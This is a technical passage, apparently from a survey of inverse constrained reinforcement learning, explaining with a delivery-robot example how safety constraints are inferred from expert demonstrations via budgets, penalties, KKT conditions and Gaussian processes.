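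The calculation fails if the learner mistakes (1, 1) for another point on the boundary. The extra equation, w₁ + w₂ = b, forces both weights and the budget to be zero, so the constraint excludes nothing. An approximate fit gives a more plausible but still wrong answer. The line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the three points is x + y = 4, which has the right slope but puts two safe operators over the budget.

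To avoid this mistake, the learner has to identify which demonstrators the limit constrained. Given an operator's reward and the dynamics, it can compute the best policy for that task without any limit. If this policy earns more reward than a competent operator did, some limit must have constrained the operator. For the operator with little to deliver, the policy earns no more than the operator did, so the learner leaves (1, 1) out.

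The test doesn't show which limit was responsible. Suppose the town has two separate rules, x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 4. The operator at (1, 4) has reached the limit on y, and the one at (4, 1) has reached the limit on x. A learner that assumes a single budget computes x + y ≤ 5 and may send the robot to (5, 0), which breaks the x ≤ 4 rule on zone time. The hull avoids this error because its safety proof holds for any number of linear constraints.

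Measurement errors also cause larger mistakes here, because the learner extends a line past the points it has seen. Suppose two operators are on the true boundary at (2.4, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4), but the learner estimates the second point as (2.6, 2.5). The line through the estimates is x + 2y = 7.6, so the learner would accept (7.6, 0), which exceeds the budget by 2.6. If the operators are at (1, 4) and (4, 1), the same error of 0.1 moves the end of the line only to about (5.14, 0). Demonstrators who behave very differently are therefore much more useful than similar ones.

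### How many experts an unrestricted cost needs

If the cost can take any value for each state and action, the occupancies are the features, and Kim and colleagues assume one expert per state-action pair. They also assume that no expert's occupancy measure is a mixture of the others, and that each lies in the relative interior of the achievable set, away from its edges. They conclude in a lemma that the true cost is the only vector, up to scaling, orthogonal to the differences between the experts' occupancy measures.

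As with the two operators, experts who use up the same budget have equal costs, so the cost vector must be orthogonal to the difference between any two of their feature vectors. For the robot, (1, 4) − (4, 1) = (−3, 3), which is orthogonal to (1, 1). The interior assumption is meant to exclude experts who reached a limit of the environment before they reached the constraint, such as an operator whose robot was already at its motor's top speed.

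The lemma needs some repair, however. The entries of every occupancy measure add up to the same total, so the entries of every difference add up to zero. A cost of 1 for everything is then orthogonal to all the differences too, and so is the true cost plus any constant. There are further ambiguities of this kind. Choose any number V(s) for each state, and add to the cost of each state and action

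V(s) − γ × (the expected value of V at the next state).

Occupancy measures obey balance equations, so this shaping term raises every policy's expected cost by the same amount, the average of V over the starting states. No set of expert demonstrations can show whether the cost includes such a term. This is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same, because the learner can raise the budget by that amount and get the same safe set of policies.

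For a grid with 100 reachable cells and 5 actions in each, the lemma requires 500 experts, but only 400 unknowns remain after removing the shaping terms. So 400 experts who use up the budget are enough, if none of their occupancy measures lies in the flat surface through the others. This condition is stricter than requiring that none be a mixture of the others. For example, no corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, but each lies in the plane through them.

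The interior assumption, by contrast, is too strict. An expert in the interior of the achievable set could shift its behaviour slightly in any direction that the dynamics allow. It is optimal only if no shift within the budget increases its reward, so its reward must be a multiple of the cost, apart from shaping terms. Every expert would then have to be rewarded for exactly what the constraint limits. An expert at the edge of the achievable set is just as informative if it has used up the budget. For example, operators at (5, 0) and (0, 5) determine the line x + y = 5 as well as the original two do. The condition that matters is that the constraint binds every expert, as Kim and colleagues say in words.

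They consider exact recovery a "red herring" in realistic problems, since a constraint only has to be correct in places the learner has a reason to visit. Exact recovery becomes feasible when the class of possible costs is small. In two of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had a single task and either a speed limit of 0.75 or a straight boundary it was not allowed to cross. The learner could choose only linear functions of speed or position. After ten rounds, the gap between the learned and true constraints, averaged over three random seeds, was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. When the expert's actions were noisy, the learner no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but its policy was as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

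### Why a penalty cannot always replace a constraint

A simpler approach would be to drop the budget and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something undesirable. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that a learner can pick up safety implicitly from a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour, but argues that safety has to be explicit to transfer efficiently to new tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove two limits on what penalties can do, and a single-state decision problem is enough to show both.

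Suppose the robot chooses once between a slow step and a fast step, and goes fast with probability p. The town allows it to go fast at most half the time, so p ≤ ½. A slow step has reward 0. A fast step has reward 2 on an ordinary delivery and 6 on an urgent one. The best safe policy for either kind of delivery is p = ½.

If a penalty λ for each fast step replaces the limit, the expected reward on an ordinary delivery is p(2 − λ). The robot always goes fast if λ is below 2 and never does if λ is above 2, so p = ½ is optimal only when λ = 2. On an urgent delivery, the penalty has to be 6 for the same reason. No single penalty therefore makes both demonstrated policies optimal, even though the learner knows both rewards. Penalising or rewarding slow steps as well doesn't help, because only the difference between the two actions' rewards affects the choice.

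The other limit appears even with one task. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated policy, p = ½, optimal. The expected reward is linear in p, and a linear function has a maximum inside an interval only if it is constant. So any reward the algorithm returns must be the same for both actions, which makes p = 1 optimal too. Maximising this reward therefore does not favour the safe policy over the unsafe one.

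Lindner and colleagues use a slightly stricter example, in which slow steps are also limited to half the time. The only safe policy is then p = ½, and every deterministic policy is unsafe. Since an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, a solver can easily return one of these unsafe policies.

Both arguments depend on a positive budget. If the town banned fast steps, any penalty above 6 would lead to p = 0 on both kinds of delivery, without ties. More generally, if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy satisfies the hard constraint, then for any bounded range of rewards, a large enough penalty enforces the constraint. The two results therefore don't rule out using penalties for absolute prohibitions, although a penalty of 7 would fail on a delivery with a reward of 10 for speed.

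The choice of solver also matters. According to Liu and colleagues, work on inverse constrained reinforcement learning commonly adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The bonus breaks the tie in the example. If its weight is 1, the best policy on an ordinary delivery goes fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ−2)), which equals ½ only at λ = 2. The bonus makes this penalty work for ordinary deliveries, but the penalty still doesn't transfer to urgent ones, where the probability of going fast becomes 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98.

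The driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues fit this pattern. Controllers trained with learned penalties broke constraints even on familiar tasks, and did so much more often when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think the increase probably happened because the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward.

### Rescaling the penalty for each task

Kim and colleagues reply that the result about shared penalties does not apply to their method, because they scale the learned constraint differently for each task. In the one-state example, the shared cost would be 1 for a fast step, with a multiplier of 2 for ordinary deliveries and 6 for urgent ones. Their reply is valid for the result about shared penalties, but it doesn't address the result about ties, since always going fast is still optimal at the right multiplier.

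Their solver gets around the ties differently, by keeping the budget. It starts with a multiplier of zero and finds the policy that maximizes the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. It then raises the multiplier if the policy's cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below. After many rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found.

Suppose an ordinary delivery has a budget of ½, and the solver changes the multiplier by the full difference between cost and budget and chooses the fast policy when there is a tie. The multiplier then rises from 0 to 2.5 in steps of ½ while the policy stays fast. After that, it alternates between 2.5, where the policy is slow, and 2, where the policy is fast. After 100 rounds, 52 of the policies are fast, so the mixture has a cost of 0.52. On an urgent delivery, the multiplier takes longer to rise, and the mixture's cost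 is 0.56. The excess over ½ shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The solver therefore approaches the randomised policy that no fixed penalty could single out, but it needs a budget to do so.

For a single demonstrated task, Kim and colleagues set the budget to the expert's own cost. A new task has no expert, so they use a budget of zero, assuming that the experts' expected cost, averaged over tasks, is at most zero. Because their costs can be negative, a zero budget doesn't make the limit a hard constraint. For example, a cost of ½ for a fast step and −½ for a slow one, with a budget of zero, is the same rule as p ≤ ½. Here again, moving a constant between the cost and the budget leaves the rule unchanged, which is why their lemma could not identify the cost uniquely.

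### Learning a budget from averages

In early work on constraint inference, Scobee and Sastry looked for outright prohibitions. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee, Liu and Poupart, 2023) addresses soft constraints, which have a positive budget. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call this method "deep constraint correction" and list it among those that handle continuous states and actions and random dynamics. The method still requires a known reward.

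How hard it is to learn the budget depends on what else is unknown. Suppose the learner knows that zone time and speed count equally. The three operators then have costs of 5, 5 and 2, and since all of them were safe, the budget must be at least 5. This holds even if none of the operators is good at the job. A budget of 5 is the largest the learner can certify from these recordings. Using the mean of the three costs, 4, would be unnecessarily strict.

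For this comparison, the learner has to use each operator's expected cost, not the cost of the worst individual run. The robot that picks its policy at random each morning stays within the budget on average but incurs a cost of 10 on its worst days. If the learner took 10 as the budget, it would allow other policies to incur that cost every day. When the weights are also unknown, the learner can fix the budget at any positive number and scale the cost instead, because only the ratio of cost to budget matters.

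### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

Inverse constraint learning with a multiplier involves three nested optimisations. The outermost chooses a cost, the middle one tunes the multiplier for that cost, and the innermost trains a policy. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* points out that inferring a constraint when the reward is known should be easier than inferring a whole reward, but the added level of optimisation may make the problem harder to solve.

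Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the middle level. They argue that the multiplier adds nothing if the class of possible costs contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2 has the same effect on the policy as a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 1, so the learner can search directly for the scaled cost. They also prove that when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, any solution that inverse reinforcement learning finds in a suitably shifted class of rewards also solves the inverse constraint problem.

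This equivalence concerns one known reward at a time, so it is compatible with the impossibility of a shared penalty. In the one-state example, the learner would find a scaled cost of 2 for ordinary deliveries and 6 for urgent ones, and neither would work for the other task. The regret bounds of Kim and colleagues do not cover the reduction, because they assume a compact class of costs and a class that contains arbitrarily large costs is not compact. Hugessen and colleagues consider this a small loss in practice, since large neural networks often violate the conditions for those bounds anyway.

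They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured the three-level methods partly for engineering reasons, so they proposed several changes to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One keeps the learned cost mostly positive, so that it penalises behaviour but rarely rewards it, and pushes the cost towards zero on the expert's data. Another uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing. They also reset the last layer of the policy network from time to time, since a policy trained before the cost is well learned can get stuck in unconstrained behaviour.

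Hugessen and colleagues report that the simplified method performed as well as the three-level methods or better on simulated continuous-control tasks designed for constraint inference, and that it was easier to implement and tune. This is good evidence that the middle level is unnecessary for reproducing safe behaviour on a given task, but it does not show whether the learned penalty would be useful on a different task.

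### The costs consistent with an expert

When many costs explain the same behaviour, a learner can try to estimate all of them. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) characterises the set of these costs for a known reward and a finite number of states and actions. Its main tool is the reward advantage of an action, the extra total reward from taking that action once and then returning to the expert's policy.

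Suppose the robot's expert always takes a street that reaches the customer in 22 minutes. Crossing the market square would take 18 minutes and a back lane 25, and the reward depends only on time.

| Move | Reward advantage | Future cost under any consistent cost function |
|---|---|---|
| The street, which the expert takes | none | equal to the expert's |
| The market square | positive | higher than the expert's |
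| The back lane | negative | no higher than the expert's |

An optimal expert would have crossed the square if it could, so the square must be costly. The entry for the back lane reflects the preference for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. The expert had no reason to use the lane, so the learner doesn't penalise it, even if the council has closed it. In two of the four gridworlds in their experiments, the learner never recovered the whole constraint because parts of it made no difference to the expert's best route. The missing parts don't matter on the demonstrated task, but they might matter for a delivery to a house on the lane.

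The same conditions imply that every consistent cost is the sum of a weighted reward advantage and a shaping term. The first term penalises moves that would have earned more than the expert's. The second is the kind of term that prevented the cost from being identified from the experts' demonstrations, and it is zero for hard constraints.

Yue, Li and Liu assume that either the constraint is hard or the expert never randomises. This excludes the robot that goes fast half the time. Its fast step costs 1 and its average cost is ½, so even the true cost violates the requirement that every action the expert takes has the same future cost. Since some constrained problems have only randomised optimal policies, the assumption rules out the cases where penalties work least well.

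To estimate the set, the learner explores the environment, records where each action leads, and observes what the expert would do in the states it visits. One of their algorithms directs exploration towards the states and actions where the cost estimate could be most wrong. It stops when, with probability at least 1 − δ, each truly consistent cost has an estimated counterpart whose predicted future costs are within ε, and each estimated cost has a true counterpart. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is at most of the order of

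κ² S A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The factor κ is

κ = γ C (R(3 + γ)/m + 1 − γ),

where C is the largest possible cost, R the largest possible reward and m the smallest non-zero reward advantage in absolute value. If the square saves the robot only a second, m is tiny, and the learner needs a great many samples to be sure that it is a short cut at all. The bound also grows very quickly with the planning horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ from a million to a trillion.

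A second algorithm explores only with policies that could still be optimal given the current estimates. Its bound is never worse than the first algorithm's and improves when the budget is tight. In gridworlds where the agent occasionally moved in an unintended direction, it was the most sample-efficient of six exploration strategies. Yue, Li and Liu leave lower bounds on the number of samples needed to later work.

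### Reward corrections and explicit costs on new tasks

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare explicit costs with penalties of the kind Hugessen and colleagues learn. They call such a penalty a reward correction, a number added to the known reward of each state and action so that the expert becomes optimal without any constraint. They derive an upper bound on the samples needed to estimate the set of valid corrections and compare it with a bound for the set of consistent costs, both under uniform sampling.

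| What the learner estimates | Upper bound on samples, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|
| Reward corrections | 4γ²R² S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) |
| Explicit costs | 3γ²κ² S A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²) |

Yue and colleagues summarise the difference as a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. They attribute it to the reward advantages, which a learner must estimate before deciding which actions to penalise. But κ makes the difference even larger. If rewards and costs are at most 1 and the smallest advantage is 0.1, the larger bound is about 93,000 times the smaller one.

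Both figures are upper limits, and either could be far above what a good algorithm needs, so explicit costs may not need 93,000 times as much data. The error ε also measures different things in the two rows, an error in a reward correction and an error in a cost. The comparison is consistent with the simplified method's good performance, but it doesn't prove that explicit costs are inherently harder to learn.

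The argument for explicit costs is that they transfer to tasks with different rewards. Suppose the town bans fast steps completely, and the learner watches an expert go slowly on an ordinary delivery, where a fast step would have a reward of 2. Any correction of −2 or lower explains this behaviour, so the learner might settle on −3. That correction is too small for an urgent delivery, where a fast step has a reward of 6. The corrected reward is 3, so the robot always goes fast. A learner that inferred a cost of 1 for fast steps and a budget of zero would still go slowly, because any positive cost exceeds the budget, whatever the reward.

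Yue and colleagues prove more generally that differences in rewards or dynamics between the old and new environments can cancel a transferred correction, whereas transferred costs preserve safety in the critical regions both environments share. They report that their experiments support the trade-off between fewer samples and safer transfer. They also state how similar two environments must be for a transferred cost to lead to a nearly optimal policy.

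The restriction to shared critical regions matters because a learner that never had a reason to penalise the back lane has no cost to transfer there. Soft constraints add a complication because their costs can include a shaping term, which raises every policy's cost equally only under the dynamics for which it was computed. If the streets ice over and the robot's moves lead to different places, two costs that were equivalent on dry roads may classify different policies as safe.

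A designer who has already learned scaled penalties for several tasks may still be able to turn them into a constraint. In the one-state example, the penalties of 2 and 6 are both multiples of a cost of 1 per fast step, and the budget is the experts' average of half a fast step per delivery. With more states, the penalties may also contain different shaping terms, which the designer would have to remove before comparing the penalties.

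## Boxes, polytopes and smooth surfaces recovered from optimality conditions

If a town bans robots from its market, the ban is a hard constraint, so the learner needs a safe set of states instead of a safe set of policies. Drivers detour around the forbidden area, and a learner that knows the driver's reward and the vehicle's dynamics can infer the constraint from the detour.

Suppose the delivery robot has to get past the closed market, from (0, 0) to (4, 0), in four steps of at most 1.5 blocks each. Positions are in blocks east and north of the depot. The town checks the robot's position once per step, so the constraint applies only to those waypoints. The operator minimises the sum of the squared step lengths, which favours short, even steps. Robotics papers call this sum a cost, but "effort" makes it clearer that the sum describes what the operator wants rather than what the town limits.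 The operator drives through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1), with an effort of 8. The straight route through (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) would take an effort of 4. The learner doesn't know that the closed area lies between 1 and 3 blocks east and reaches from the southern edge of the map to 2 blocks north.

### Cheaper paths as evidence of danger

As in the 25-cell world, any path that takes less effort than a competent operator's and obeys the known constraints must break the unknown one. Chou and colleagues could list all such paths in that small world, but a continuous map has infinitely many, so they sample them with an algorithm called hit-and-run. A path with three free waypoints is a point in a six-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstrated path, the algorithm picks a random direction in this space and finds the segment along which paths still take less effort than the demonstration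 and obey the known constraints. It then jumps to a random point on the segment and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over all such paths.

When the dynamics are linear and the effort is quadratic, the lower-effort paths form an ellipsoid, and the algorithm finds the ends of each segment by solving a quadratic equation. In harder cases, it tries a point in a wide interval and shrinks the interval whenever the point fails. This variant also converges to a uniform distribution, but more slowly.

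The learner then divides the map into cells and gives each cell a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variables must add up to 0 along every demonstration and to at least 1 along every sampled path. These requirements form an integer programme, whose solutions are the sets of unsafe cells that fit the evidence.

The learner can infer more from a sampled path that differs from the demonstration in fewer places. The straight route shows only that at least one of its three waypoints is forbidden, which excludes one of the eight ways to label three cells. If the learner moves only the middle waypoint, to (2, 1.5), the effort is 6.5 and the other two waypoints are known to be safe, so (2, 1.5) must be forbidden. The same reasoning applies to every point less than 1 block from (2, 1) that the robot can reach in one step from both neighbouring waypoints.

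The programme usually has many solutions. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, Chou and colleagues set one cell to safe and check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is certainly unsafe. This takes one check per cell, and the checks can run in parallel.

The listed cells all lie inside the true unsafe region but may not cover all of it, so a robot that avoids only those cells may still enter an unsafe cell that the learner could not confirm. The grid method can certify a cell as safe only if a demonstrator crossed it.

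The list also includes only states near the edge of the unsafe region. To identify a single state as unsafe, the learner must know that all the others on the path are safe, so the unsafe state is at most one step from a safe one. Chou and colleagues prove that the certified states form a shell along the edge of the region, no deeper than the longest possible step. The shell often has gaps. If effort is path length, for example, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the learner can't learn anything from it about the states on either side.

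Even the listed cells can be wrong if a cell is partly safe, or if a path crosses an unsafe cell between two points where the learner checks the path. The programme may then wrongly list a safe cell on the same path. In an experiment with a simulated car that could not turn sharply, the list included a cluster of safe cells beside the obstacle.

With simpler dynamics and a preference for smooth regions, the programme recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error. The errors were largest when the demonstrations came from people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. For these, Chou and colleagues treated paths with less than 90 per cent of the driver's effort as certainly unsafe, and those between 90 and 100 per cent as unsafe with a probability that fell to zero across that range. The method can also learn limits on a feature, such as slope, instead of on position. From one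 safe path over hilly ground, it recovered a slope limit of 0.05 exactly, on a grid with steps of 0.005.

### Certified regions from a known shape

A grid becomes impractical in many dimensions. With 20 cells per axis, a grid over the joint angles of a seven-jointed robot arm would have 1.28 billion cells. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, replace the cells with a shape described by a few parameters, such as a box, a polytope, or a union of these. The learner looks for parameters that leave every demonstrated state outside the shape and put at least one state of each sampled path inside it. It can generate the paths with a simulator alone, without equations for the dynamics.

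Suppose the market is known to be a single box that starts at the southern edge of the map, and the learner has sampled paths by moving the middle waypoint. The northern edge must then be at exactly 2 blocks. The western edge can be anywhere between 1 and 1.5 blocks east, and the eastern edge anywhere between 2.5 and 3. Every combination gives a consistent box, so the learner certifies a point as inside or outside the market only if that holds for all of these boxes.

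| Ground | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At or west of 1, at or east of 3, or at or north of 2 | safe in every consistent box |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 east, south of 2 | unsafe in every consistent box |
| The two half-block strips in between | undecided |

The learner can now certify ground as safe even where nobody drove, and the ground it certifies as unsafe is no longer a thin shell. To classify a state, it requires the state to be unsafe and checks whether any consistent box remains. If none does, the state is certainly safe. Likewise, if no consistent box remains when the state is required to be safe, the state is certainly unsafe. Chou and colleagues also certify whole volumes, by finding the distance from an unsafe state to the nearest state that some consistent shape allows. For (2, 1), the nearest such state is half a block to the east or west, so the square that extends half a block in each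 direction from (2, 1) is certainly unsafe.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) bring the two versions together and prove that the method can recover inner approximations of both the safe and the unsafe set.

Most of this certainty comes from the assumption that there is only one box. If the town might have closed a second area of unknown size, a small box could cover any spot that no demonstrator visited. The learner could then certify only the demonstrated positions as safe, as in the grid method. When the number of boxes is unknown, Chou and colleagues start with a simple shape and add to it until it fits the data.

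### Why a bent path reveals an edge

Sampling assumes that the demonstrated path has the lowest cost of all safe paths. People often choose worse paths, for example by going north around an obstacle when the southern route is also safe and shorter. The sampler would then wrongly mark the southern route as unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes only that no small, safe change to the path would lower its cost.

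They express this assumption with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions. Under mild regularity assumptions, every local optimum of a constrained problem satisfies them. Write each inequality constraint as g ≤ 0, so that g is zero at the edge of the permitted region and negative inside it. The conditions require that

1. the path satisfies every constraint;
2. each inequality constraint has a multiplier λ that is at least zero;
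3. λg = 0, so a multiplier can be positive only where the path touches the constraint;
4. the gradient of the effort, plus each constraint's gradient times its multiplier, adds up to zero.

Equations such as the dynamics enter the fourth condition in the same way, except that their multipliers can have either sign.

In the example, only the waypoints can move. For a waypoint p between neighbours a and c, the gradient of the effort is 4p − 2(a + c). This is zero when p is halfway between its neighbours, as (1, 1) and (3, 1) are. Their multipliers can therefore be zero, and they show only that the robot may be there. At (2, 2) the gradient is

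4 × (2, 2) − 2 × [(1, 1) + (3, 1)] = (0, 4).

Effort would fall if this waypoint moved south, so something must have stopped the operator from moving it. If the northern edge of the market is at height h, the constraint on a waypoint directly above it is h − y ≤ 0, where y is the waypoint's distance north. The gradient of this constraint is (0, −1), and the fourth condition becomes

(0, 4) + λ (0, −1) = (0, 0),

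which gives λ = 4. Since the multiplier is positive, the third condition requires h − 2 = 0, which puts the edge at 2 blocks north. The size of the multiplier also has a meaning. If the edge moved south, the operator's effort would start to fall at a rate of 4 per block.

Under the weaker assumption about the operator, the market must lie directly south of (2, 2), but its western edge could be anywhere between 1 and 2 blocks east, and its eastern edge anywhere between 2 and 3. The ground known to be unsafe therefore shrinks from a strip one block wide to a line.

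### Solving for the shape and the multipliers together

A learner that knows the path has to find the edges and the multipliers at the same time, which is difficult for two reasons. A waypoint is outside a box if it is beyond any one of the edges, so the learner has to choose which edge. The third condition also multiplies two unknowns, λ and the position of the edge.

Variables that can only be 0 or 1 make both manageable. To choose an edge, the learner writes the requirement for a northern edge as y ≥ h − M(1 − z), where M is a very large number. The waypoint must be north of the edge if z = 1, while z = 0 makes the requirement too loose to have any effect. At least one edge of each box must have z = 1. Similar variables replace the product in the third condition with a choice between a zero multiplier and an edge that touches the waypoint.

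This reformulation is exact when the directions of the edges are known and only their positions are unknown. It gives a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard solvers accept. If the directions are unknown too, the fourth condition also contains products of unknowns, and Chou and colleagues use a relaxed version.

As written, the programme for unions of boxes appears to require less than local optimality does. It checks that an edge of a box lines up with the waypoint, but not that the box is next to the waypoint. In the example, a box further east whose northern edge was also at 2 would satisfy the programme, although it could not have stopped the robot at (2, 2). The certified regions are still correct, but these extra solutions make them smaller.

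The programme can also treat parts of the demonstrator's reward as unknown. If the operator might enjoy the view from the north, the learner has to consider that preference as well as the market as an explanation for the detour. Chou and colleagues tested the 2020 method on simulated robot arms and quadrotors, with constraints in up to 23 dimensions, and report that it outperformed their two earlier methods.

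### When the certified ground is really safe

The guarantee has a short proof. If the true parameters are among the consistent ones, then a state that every consistent shape allows is also a state that the true shape allows. The certified safe set is then an inner approximation. For this to hold,

- the true unsafe region must belong to the assumed family of shapes;
- the demonstrations must be safe and satisfy the optimality conditions exactly;
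- the dynamics must be correct, and the true reward must be among those the learner considers;
- the learner must certify only what all the consistent shapes share.

A single solution of the programme has no such guarantee, even if it fits every demonstration perfectly.

Suppose the operator is too cautious and drives through (1, 1.1), (2, 2.2) and (3, 1.1). The gradient at the middle waypoint is then (0, 4.4), so the learner puts the northern edge at 2.2 and wrongly excludes a strip of safe ground a fifth of a block wide. This error is only inconvenient, but a careless demonstration can also be dangerous. If the learner's model allows only one closed area and an operator makes a needless detour around an open car park, the learner will place the closed area there. It may then certify the market, which is actually closed, as safe.

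Further demonstrations may expose the error by leaving the programme without a solution. The 2019 method then looks for a shape that explains as many of the sampled unsafe paths as possible, while the 2020 method minimises the total violation of the third and fourth conditions. Both still keep the demonstrated states outside the unsafe region, but they return a best fit, and the proof no longer applies.

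Assuming the wrong shape can do as much damage, even with perfect demonstrators. For example, a learner that fits a box to an L-shaped closed area would certify one arm as safe if the operators had only ever gone around the other.

### Smooth surfaces and requested demonstrations

If the unsafe region's family of shapes is unknown, a learner can fit a smooth function instead. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to represent the constraint function g, which is zero at the edge of the unsafe region. At each point, the Gaussian process gives a best estimate of g and a variance, which is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

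The data on g come from the KKT conditions. For each waypoint, a linear programme checks whether the known constraints alone can balance the gradient of the effort. If they can't, the path must be touching the unknown constraint, so g is zero there. In the market example, this happens only at (2, 2). The conditions also give the direction of g's gradient at that point, and therefore which way the unsafe region lies.

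Since the variance shows where the boundary is still uncertain, it can be used to choose the most helpful demonstrations to request. Qiu and colleagues draw several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process. On the boundary of each, they find the point with the highest variance, then choose a start and a goal that should make the demonstrator's path touch that point. If the unsafe region bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, it works better to place them on a line across the boundary. The method requests both demonstrations because the boundary's shape is unknown.

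The baseline used random starts and goals. Accuracy here is the share of randomly sampled positions that the learner correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system and obstacle | Requested demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, three curved obstacles | 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% | 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
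| Point robot in a plane, rectangular obstacle | 97.62% | 96.92% |

The rectangle gave the lowest accuracy and the smallest improvement, perhaps because a smooth function rounds off corners. Qiu and colleagues also ran the method on a real seven-jointed arm. They show that it misclassified fewer positions than with random demonstrations, but give no accuracy figure because seven dimensions are hard to sample.

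High accuracy does not make the learned safe set an inner approximation, because some of the remaining errors are unsafe positions that the learner marks as safe. The requests are also risky, since most of the proposed starts and goals needed an estimated probability of being safe of only 0.55, and some only 0.3. This is harmless in simulation, but with a real robot someone would have to check each request before carrying it out.

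### Agents that get in each other's way

So far, the demonstrator has been the only agent on the map. Suppose two robots swap places on an open street, one going from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the other from (4, 0) to (0, 0). Halfway through, the first is at (2, 1) and the second is at (2, −1), and both then return to the middle of the street. A learner that looked only at the first robot would conclude that the ground just south of (2, 1) is forbidden.

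The remedy is to apply the KKT conditions to each robot while treating the other's path as fixed. If neither robot can save effort by slightly changing its own path, the two paths form a local Nash equilibrium. In the example, the first robot's waypoints are (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 0.5), so the gradient of its effort at the middle waypoint is (0, 2). If the robots must stay at least d blocks apart, the constraint is d² minus the squared distance between them. Its gradient for the first robot is (0, −4), so its multiplier is ½. Because the multiplier is positive, the robots must be exactly d blocks apart, which gives d = 2. The second robot's conditions give the same value.

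Zhang, Chiu and Chou developed this approach in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games From Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2026), which builds on the 2020 method. It also requires each agent in the demonstrations to respond well to the others. If one robot gives way more than it needs to, the learner will overestimate the required distance.

### Learned dynamics and counterfactual paths

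All of these inferences depend on the dynamics. Suppose the robot crosses open ground from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and a gust carries it 0.4 blocks north during the second step. An operator who expects the gust steers 0.1 blocks south in every step, so the robot is 0.1 blocks south of the direct line after one step, 0.2 north after two and 0.1 north after three. A learner whose model has no gust calculates a gradient of −0.8 at the first waypoint and 0.8 at the second. It infers forbidden ground just north of the first waypoint and just south of the second, although the whole area is open.

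Zhang and colleagues fit a neural network to the demonstrated movements and use it in place of known dynamics. They prove that a small error in the network causes an error in the recovered parameters that is at most proportional to it. This result holds only near a well-behaved solution, and the constant of proportionality may be large.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the approach on constraints with one unknown number, using one expert trajectory per task. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, the mixed-integer programme recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. For a simulated swimmer it returned 0.0484 instead of 0.04, and for a two-legged runner that had to stay above position −3 it returned −2.98. The worst result was −2.05 for a four-legged robot with the same limit of −3. They link this error to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions poorly. The programme has to permit every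 demonstrated position, so this expert can't have gone below −2.05, and the programme returned the position where the expert stopped instead of the true limit. All three errors were on the cautious side. A version of ICSDICE, an offline method that also learns from possibly unsafe data, returned −1.23 for the runner and −3.99 for the four-legged robot, which would allow the four-legged robot to go almost one unit beyond its limit.

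When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use a second neural network to represent it. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), again uses lower-cost paths to infer what is unsafe. It randomly changes the actions in 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, then uses the learned dynamics to predict the outcomes of both the original and changed actions. If the changed actions are predicted to earn more reward, CF-KKT treats their path as unsafe, without anyone having to drive it.

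The comparison must include an estimate of the future reward from the final state, because 24 high-reward steps might leave the robot in a bad position. With this correction, the inference has a proof like the one for hit-and-run. If the changed path were safe, the expert could have taken it, continued optimally and received more reward than it did, which contradicts the expert's optimality. The proof assumes a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and exact future rewards, but CF-KKT has none of these in practice.

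It also shows only that some state on the path is unsafe. CF-KKT trains the network to give the whole path a high average constraint value, so it can also penalise safe states. Zhang and colleagues checked how often this happens and compared the resulting policies with those from ICSDICE over ten random seeds.

| Simulated task and limit | States on the selected paths that were truly unsafe | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations per 1,000 steps, CF-KKT |
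|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 85% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 100% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 75% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 87% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
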